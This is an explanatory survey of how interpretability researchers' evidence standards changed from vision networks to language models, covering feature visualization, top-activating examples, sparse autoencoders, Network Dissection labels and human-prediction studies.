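# How standards of evidence in neural network interpretability changed between vision networks and language models

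## Background: from image classifiers to language models

Neural network interpretability is the study of how a trained network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a network's general shape and the data it learns from, but a training algorithm sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it processes its input. Nobody records what each weight is for, so interpretability researchers try to work it out after training. The best-known line of this research began with image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as "beagle" or "sports car". Since 2021 it has mostly dealt with language models, the networks behind chatbots. The evidence that researchers offer for an interpretation changed with this shift, partly because text differs from images and partly because the researchers who moved to language brought their habits with them.

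Interpretations differ in how much they claim. Suppose a researcher calls part of an image classifier a dog detector. The weakest reading is that the part becomes active when a photograph shows a dog. But a fur detector would behave in nearly the same way. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the programme for much of this research, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) complained that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with the object. A stronger reading adds that later parts of the network rely on the signal, so switching it off would change the network's answer. An even stronger one explains how the network computes the signal. In their proposed definition of the field, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is causal, concerns the model itself and could be proved false by an experiment.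 By that measure, the weakest reading is a useful description of when the part becomes active, but hardly an explanation.

### Neurons, features, circuits and dictionaries

A *neuron*, or unit, is one element of a hidden layer, a layer between input and output. It holds a single number, called its activation. The network computes this number by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight and adding up the results. Many networks then replace a negative total with zero. An image classifier repeats this calculation at every position in the image, and a language model repeats it at every word or piece of a word. The early circuits researchers studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, neuron by neuron. One neuron in its middle layers becomes active for cars.

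A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle, a floppy ear or, in text, a mention of Colorado. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. Olah and colleagues allowed for features that involve several neurons by defining a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, "neuron 3 plus half of neuron 8" can represent something that neither neuron represents alone.

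A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. For example, InceptionV1's car neuron takes input from window and wheel features in earlier layers, and responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Those features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a small circuit.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits harder to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them may represent any of 25 connections.

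*Superposition* is the hypothesis that polysemantic neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the layer's activation measures 1 along that feature's arrow and −½ along the other two, and replacing negative numbers with zero recovers the correct values exactly. If two features are active together at strength 1, each measures only ½. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together. It also works better in bigger layers, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Olah and colleagues proposed the idea after finding a car feature that InceptionV1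 seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. One of them, Cammarata, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes the activations x of one layer and turns them into a much longer list f of m numbers, each zero or positive. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂, a sum of learned directions, one for each entry in the list and each multiplied by that entry. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

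L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a list with fewer active entries. (Some later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.) In the example with three arrows, suppose the dictionary consists of those arrows and only the first feature is on. The list (1, 0, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly. So does (2, 1, 1), because the three arrows add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so training favours the list with one active entry. The loss doesn't measure what the original network does with the activation, or whether a person can make sense of an entry. Researchers have to show those things separately, and how well they have done so is disputed.

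### From saliency maps to circuits

In the late 2010s, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency, according to *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's (2024) history of the field. A saliency map colours each pixel of a photograph by its importance to the network's answer. The usual method calculates how much the score for "beagle", for example, would change if that pixel changed a little. In a typical picture, the ears and muzzle might be highlighted. The map shows which pixels mattered in one image but not what the network computed from them, and by 2020 several papers had questioned whether the maps identified even the important pixels reliably.

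The alternative took shape in *Distill*, an online journal for machine learning. Nielsen (2017) announced its launch on 20 March 2017 and described its ideal article as an interactive medium in which readers could work directly with models. The format suited researchers whose results were images. Later that year Chris Olah and two colleagues published a guide there to feature visualization, which optimizes an image to strongly activate a chosen neuron. From March 2020 to April 2021 a group around Olah, then at OpenAI, published the Circuits thread, a series on InceptionV1. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which *Distill*'s page for the thread described as a large number but one that a group effort could tackle.

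*Zoom In* opened the series with three claims. The first was that features, which it treated as directions, are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called universality, was that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

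The evidence for the claims was uneven. For features, the group had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and had seven separate lines of argument about one family, the curve detectors. For universality, they had seen a couple of low-level features recur in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and they called this evidence anecdotal. Universality matters because it would let researchers compile something like a periodic table of features and use it across models. Without it, they would have to start again with each important network, and a method's success on image classifiers would be weaker evidence that it would work on language models.

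Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability work with a benchmark that scores methods, and others wanted studies of whether people find an explanation helpful. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which an experiment should be able to refute a claim about a network, and someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They modelled their tests of neurons on visual neuroscience. They acknowledged that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about how a whole model behaves.

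The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates from this series. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency. Its meaning soon broadened, and they count four current meanings: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network; any research that looks at a network's internals; anything by members of one particular community; and interpretability research in general. Only the first and strictest meaning commits a researcher to a standard of evidence.

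### Why the work moved to text, and what changed there

Interpretability moved to language models largely because of where its researchers worked. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls leaving with Olah to start Anthropic, now a leading developer of language models, and deciding to make interpretability central to the company and apply it to language. Language models were also becoming the most important systems. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Anthropic's first long report on the subject, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that makers and users kept finding new abilities in these models, some of them harmful, even years after training. They hoped that reverse engineering would explain such problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe newcomers from outside language research, some from outside machine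 learning, who were drawn in by the argument that language models threaten human existence.

These are good reasons to want to understand language models, but they are not reasons to expect language models to be easier to understand than image classifiers, or better for testing whether an interpretability method works.

An image is a grid of numbers that can each go up or down by a small amount, so a researcher can start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step until a neuron responds strongly. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and "cat" can't be changed slightly toward "dog" to get another token. Adjusting a language model's input numbers step by step usually produces values that match no token. Text also has an advantage, because its smallest pieces mean something to a reader and single pixels don't.

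The networks differ as much as their inputs. Modern language models are transformers, and a transformer's distinctive parts are its attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, if x_j is the list of numbers that the model holds at position j, a head adds this to position i:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

In a transformer's attention head, the matrix W_O W_V is fixed after training and determines what the head copies. The numbers A_ij determine how much it takes from each position. The model computes them anew for every text, so part of the connection between positions exists only while the model is processing that text. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the weights between two neurons form a small grid, for instance five by five, that stays the same for every photograph, and a researcher can print the grid as a picture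 and read it.

Transformers also pass information between layers differently. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running total called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Every layer reads from this total and adds its output to it, so a layer can directly influence any later one. Multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights between them. They point out two problems for interpreting the stream. First, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. Second, the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions,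 so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already added their output to it.

Elhage and colleagues began with toy transformers of at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96. Their main discovery was the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model with such a head predicts B, because the head finds an earlier A and copies the token that came after it. An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer, so it appears only in models with at least two layers of attention. The team had removed the layers that contain ordinary neurons, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness.

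That was a large change from InceptionV1, where researchers had mainly studied single neurons and drawn most of their evidence from them. Amodei recalls that a few neurons in language models made immediate sense, but the vast majority looked like an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Anyone who wanted to repeat the vision programme on text first had to find a different unit to study.

### Two communities and where they published

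Natural language processing already had its own interpretability researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models back to 2016. A dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, followed in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the subject a track at its main conference. These researchers had argued for years about correlation and causation, and about whether a model's attention map explains its decisions. They had also been through a crisis over probes, which are small classifiers used to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Critics showed that without careful design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, and the community responded with stricter controls and causal tests.

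According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the circuits researchers arrived without engaging with any of this. Until about mid-2023, they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against formal publication altogether because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers did not know that the circuits researchers existed.

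When the newcomers began to appear at academic conferences, other researchers complained that they were overlooking or reinventing earlier work. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide, for example, credited activation patching (replacing an activation from one run of a network with the one from another run) to a paper published that year on editing facts in language models, though two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper that used it as not mechanistic, which suggests that the label depended more on who did the work than on how they did it.

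This account comes largely from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community themselves. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), gives much the same account but relies on theirs. It adds the reply from mechanistic researchers that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour than the earlier methods had. The survey's literature search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only 23 publications for 2024, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute partly to work that appeared only on blogs and forums.

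*Distill* was a journal with editors and reviewers. Its community was small, and Distill (2018) reported that the journal often needed independent acting editors to handle conflicts of interest. The Circuits thread, the founding work on circuits, went through a lighter process than a full *Distill* article. Distill described the thread as early-stage exploratory research and invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The thread's previous authors chose new articles, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed.

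On 2 July 2021 the journal Distill announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite (Distill, 2021), and its front page now lists the hiatus as indefinite. Papers already under review were exempt and published threads could continue, so the hiatus did not end the Circuits thread, whose last articles had come out that April. The editors were volunteers and burnt out. They had often spent 50 hours or more helping with early articles that they might then have to reject, and they were criticised for publishing so many articles of their own. They had also lost faith in the journal model. Olah, Cammarata and two others, who drafted the announcement, doubted how well peer review catches errors and recommended that most researchers publish their work themselves. That December, Anthropic began publishing its reports on transformers on a website it ran itself. Readers could still criticise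 the reports, but no outside editor had to approve them first.

The two communities have since drawn closer. Language researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because it attracts funding and students, and circuits researchers now submit to the large machine learning conferences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is an agenda for the field written jointly by researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities.

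Meanwhile, the object of study has kept changing. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed replacing the neuron with features found by training sparse autoencoders on language models, an approach called dictionary learning. Amodei reports that Anthropic went on to find more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems with a direct bearing on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon and that most neurons in language models are interpretable after all. Cammarata made this argument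 first, followed by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and then Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

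## Pictures and strongest examples

Researchers who studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron usually started with an image generated to activate the neuron and the photographs in a dataset that activated it most. Both kinds of evidence show what the neuron responds to when its activation is near its maximum. Critics later found, first in language models and then in image classifiers, that this can be a poor guide to what it responds to at lower activations.

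### Making a picture for a neuron

Training a network adjusts its weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the guide from *Distill*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert started with random noise and calculated a gradient: for each pixel, how much the neuron's activation would rise if the pixel's value rose slightly. They changed all the pixels a little in the direction that raised the activation, calculated the gradient again, and repeated this 2,560 times. With x for the image, a(x) for the activation and η for the size of the step, the simplest version of each step is:

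x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

On its own, this produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks meaningless to a person. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), called a regularizer, for images that look unnatural. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the resulting picture as:

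x* = arg max [a(x) − λ · R(x)]

The number λ sets how much activation the researchers will give up for a more natural image.

The regularizer partly determines what the picture shows. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, removes noise but also removes sharp edges that the neuron may respond to. Another option is to transform the image at random before each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5%. Only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes survive, so the picture can't show any sensitivity to exact position. The strictest option is to produce the image with a second network trained to generate photographs. The results look the most realistic, but it's hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the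 generator.

The three also described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusted the strengths of those waves instead of the pixels. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. The search usually ends at one of many local peaks, and the way the image is described influences which one, though in principle it doesn't change which images activate the neuron most. They couldn't tell whether the change only sped up the search or also acted as a regularizer.

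A single picture may show only one of the things that a neuron responds to. To find others, they generated several pictures at once and added a diversity term to the objective. For each picture a, let G_a be a table whose entry for neurons i and j is the product of their activations, added up over all positions in the image. The table records which patterns occur together but not where. The diversity term is:

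C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each fraction measures how similar two tables are and equals 1 if they are proportional, so C is highest when the pictures differ most. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the ordinary picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly detects fur. The photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The term can also mislead, because pushing the pictures to differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes.

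### Why researchers added photographs

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues explained that generated images show what causes a neuron to activate, because everything in them is there to raise the activation. Photographs can also contain things that only tend to appear alongside the cause. If animals in the dataset usually stand on grass, the strongest examples for a neuron that detects animal faces will contain a lot of grass. But photographs show what the neuron responds to in normal use, and they can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the generated images missed. For the curve detectors, the group also checked photographs that produced moderate activations, and found less perfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle.

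The generated image can also help a person see what the photographs have in common. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature from an image generator. The feature's strongest examples shared no object or texture. The generated images all had strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the examples turned out to share this diagonal composition.

Olah and colleagues thought the two kinds of evidence together made quite a strong argument, but the argument holds only if the generated image and the photographs activate the neuron for the same reason.

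### Why the pictures can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this assumption is false. They started with two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for doughnuts. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from feature visualizations, and it was 99.49% accurate. Then they added a neuron that passes on the feather signal if the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut signal if it doesn't. The new neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. By repeating this across the layer, they could shuffle all its visualizations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Changing the whole layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

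Their other manipulation, which needed no classifier, exploited the fact that generated images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. The team added a signal that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In ResNet-50, another image-classification network, this made the generated pictures for all 512 neurons in one layer nearly identical and did not change the network's accuracy.

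Somebody has to build such networks on purpose, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If the picture for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity in activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence is strong for output classes, which they tested, but it doesn't settle the matter for neurons in early layers, such as the curve detectors.

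*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a similar split in image encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Researchers made sparse edits to a white canvas until it scored as similar to a target it looked nothing like. When they gradually blended the edited canvas into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. If the canvas had been a faint version of the photograph, the similarity should have risen steadily.

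Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a maximum. Suppose a person knows exactly which images produce a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. No method of using those images to predict the neuron's activation on a new image can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. For any such method and any neural network, there is another network with the same highest and lowest points on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for some input. Knowing that the activation only ever rises as the inputs rise doesn't help. Among the kinds of function the researchers considered, exact prediction is guaranteed only for constants and for straight-line functions of one variable, and an image has many thousands of variables.

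This worst-case result shows that pictures alone can't rule out such behavior by neurons in real networks, but it doesn't show that the behavior occurs there.

### What defenders can still claim

Feature visualization is still a sound source of hypotheses about what a neuron can respond to, because the generated image really does activate the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend the pictures for exploration, though not for confirmation. They advise combining them with dataset examples, as the circuits researchers did, but warn that others have learned to manipulate dataset examples too. The pictures were only one of seven arguments for curve detectors. Auditing is the hardest use to defend, because an outside auditor who checks a network by looking at visualizations can't rule out that the developer has tampered with them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability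 Needs a Logic of Inference*, still cite feature visualization as a method that can produce compelling structure only weakly connected to the network's computation.

Others have tried to repair the method, partly because people often struggled to make sense of the pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimized an image until its activations in several layers were distributed like those of real images, instead of maximizing the activation. The real images were either photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate a neuron. Repeating a pattern all over the image no longer helps unless real images contain it too. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the new class pictures to the correct class, compared with 21.3% of those made by the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate network, recognized 66.6% of the new pictures, 6.7% of the old ones and 69.1% of real photographs.

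These pictures are much clearer, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Because the target distribution comes from real images, a background that is common in those images can end up in the picture. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron. The method also forces the picture's activations to resemble those of photographs, so that resemblance isn't independent evidence that the picture is faithful.

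### From pictures to lists of text

Researchers tried early on to bring feature visualization to language models, despite their discrete tokens. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used a smooth approximation to the choice of a token to produce short phrases that activated their target neurons more than the best phrases from a simple search of a text collection. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) adapted the technique to BERT, a larger language model from 2018, with little success. They could optimize the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but replacing the result with the nearest real token could lose much of the activation.

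Lists of top-activating text became the usual substitute. Researchers run a model over a large body of text, record each neuron's activations and collect the passages where they are highest. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a common version, in which each token comes with its activation on a scale such as 0 to 10. A person or another language model then writes a description of the neuron. The method suits large surveys because one pass through the text provides examples for thousands of neurons. But it keeps only half of the evidence that the vision researchers had relied on. The examples are limited to what the text collection contains, and there are no generated inputs to separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

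Optimization for text eventually became practical. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) borrowed a technique for writing adversarial prompts. Their method uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement token would raise the activation. It shortlists the 512 most promising tokens at each position, runs the model on 32 random swaps from the shortlist, and keeps the best. The objective has the same form as for images, except that R now measures how improbable the text is under a language model. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, they found a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and also to the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset search would find only if the dataset were very large.

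But the search often got stuck. In 60 runs on that neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) reached higher activations by building several starting texts token by token before making swaps. They tested this on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

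### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a list of strongest examples can badly mislead. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221, the strongest Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, the strongest sentences described events and began with a date. In the strongest sentences from the novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these datasets would have reached a convincing but wrong interpretation.

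Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the neurons that annotators examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. The annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were strongest examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the neurons with random directions, meaning arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists, so the lists gave no reason to prefer BERT's neurons to arbitrary directions. In InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

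Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three sources. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from different places in each dataset. Second, nearby sentences tend to be about similar things, so a neuron's top ten sentences can share a topic even if the neuron has nothing to do with it. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

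"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets and suggested looking for the same illusion in images. The advice also applies to InceptionV1, because the photographs Olah and colleagues used for the curve detectors came from ImageNet.

### Below the strongest activations

Both criticisms concern interpreting a neuron only from what activates it most. Ten sentences are a tiny fraction of the 164,246 in the Quora dataset, and a generated image isn't in the dataset. The next layer uses a neuron's moderate activations as well as its large ones, so an interpretation that covers only the maximum leaves out most of what the neuron passes on. The extremes can also be unrepresentative. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all places in the top-ten lists, although the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi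 and colleagues removed those sentences.

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly may not show everything it responds to. For the neuron that responds to "for example", Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 almost always came from phrases to do with examples, while many other prompts produced activations up to 5. A description based on the strongest texts would therefore be accurate only for the top of the neuron's range.

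Looking at the whole range of activations can also reveal structure that the strongest examples don't show. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than expected by chance, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest in all four datasets. So BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a concept's activations on a single neuron form a roughly bell-shaped cluster, and that different concepts can occupy different parts of the range. In one polysemantic neuron the clusters were partly distinct, but in another they overlapped completely.

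A simpler change is to sample more widely among the strongest examples. One method in *Circuit Insights* picks 15 examples from the 1,000 strongest instead of only the first few. This adds variety but still leaves out moderate activations.

For images, Zhou and colleagues replace the single best picture with a sample from a distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image according to a generator trained on natural images. If β is 0, the samples are ordinary images. As β rises, images that activate the feature become more likely, without any sharp cutoff. Zhou and colleagues show that when a cutoff is used, examples tend to cluster just above it, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced the images scored the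 clarity of the shared concept at 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for an established optimization method. The sampling is slower, and because it favours images that look natural, it may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to, such as the edits on the nearly blank canvases.

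## Scoring a description against labels, people and models

A researcher who decides from pictures and examples that a neuron "detects fur" still hasn't measured how accurate that description is. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing the neuron's activations with labels that people drew on photographs, testing whether volunteers can predict what activates the neuron, and testing whether a language model can predict its activations from a written description. Vision research used mainly labels and volunteers, while language research has relied mostly on other language models.

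### Labels drawn on photographs

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored neurons in image classifiers by how well each neuron outlined things that people had outlined by hand. The researchers built a dataset, Broden, from several collections of photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each object, part or material. They added colour labels for every pixel, and texture and scene labels for whole images. Broden let them test each neuron against nearly 1,200 concepts.

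For each neuron k, they recorded the activation at every position in every image and found the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. They enlarged the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked each pixel that reached the threshold. If M_k(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x and L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the score is their intersection over union:

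IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Suppose a neuron's marks cover 60,000 pixels across the dataset, the dog labels cover 90,000, and 30,000 pixels are in both. The union is 120,000 pixels, so the score is 0.25. If a second neuron also marked 60,000 pixels but only 10,000 of them were on dogs, the union would be 140,000 and the score 0.07. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. Both neurons would count as dog detectors, although five sixths of the second one's marks lie elsewhere. Changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to establishing what one neuron does. It also leaves out everything below the strongest 0.5% of activations.

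The team checked its labels on AlexNet, which it had trained to recognize places. Paid raters looked at 15 images with the regions that most activated a neuron highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people had been able to describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had too few colour and texture concepts to describe most of those neurons. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score even if a person would understand it at once.

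A fixed set of labels also let Bau and colleagues compare neurons with arbitrary directions. They rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced its 256 neurons with 256 random combinations of them. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and give the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In BERT, by contrast, random directions had looked as interpretable as neurons. The two studies differed in their standards as well as their networks. The annotators who studied BERT could accept any pattern they noticed, while Bau and colleagues required a match with an existing label.

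Text has no close equivalent of Broden. People can outline a dog in a photograph without knowing anything about the network, but many properties of a text, such as sarcasm or a legal tone, don't begin and end at particular words. Some language features do allow a similar check. In 2023 a team at Anthropic wrote programs to recognize Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (computer data written as letters and digits), and compared the results with features from a sparse autoencoder. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA but only 0.38 for base64. In the examples the team checked where the DNA program and the feature disagreed, the feature was nearly always right and the program had missed sequences with spaces or punctuation. A low score may therefore reflect a poor label, and most concepts are much harder to recognize with a program than DNA is.

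### Volunteers who predict activations

Labels can show that a neuron matches a concept, but not whether a person learns anything from the pictures researchers use to interpret it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using a method from the study of human perception. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated part of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

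Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no reference images. They were also almost four seconds faster with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Ten people took part in this experiment. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the result and found no significant difference between people who were familiar with image networks and people who were not.

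The task may have favoured photographs, since participants had to match their references to other photographs. Defenders of feature visualization had claimed a different advantage, that generated images show what causes an activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. For example, someone who knew that the neuron responded to a dog's eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

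The team recruited 323 people online for a task designed around the advantage that defenders of feature visualizations claimed. Participants who saw the visualizations were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs or other reference images did equally well. Those who saw no references still scored 60%, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most.

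Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original two-choice task to test whether newer networks were easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 neurons in nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Participants who saw photographs scored around 80% on all nine. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved scores, and participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1.

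Those scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the ones that activated the neuron most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also chose test photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with feature visualizations. This is direct evidence that people who have seen a neuron's strongest examples understand little about its behaviour at lower activations. The researchers considered whether the weaker photographs might activate the neuron for a separate reason, but the activations formed one smooth distribution with no separate cluster at the top. (Several concepts can still overlap within a smooth distribution.)

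### A flaw in the two-choice task

People can do better than chance on this task without knowing what a neuron responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which are almost uninformative. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a transformer image classifier, instead of the expected 50%. They could still look at the images that activated the neuron least and reject the test photograph that resembled them.

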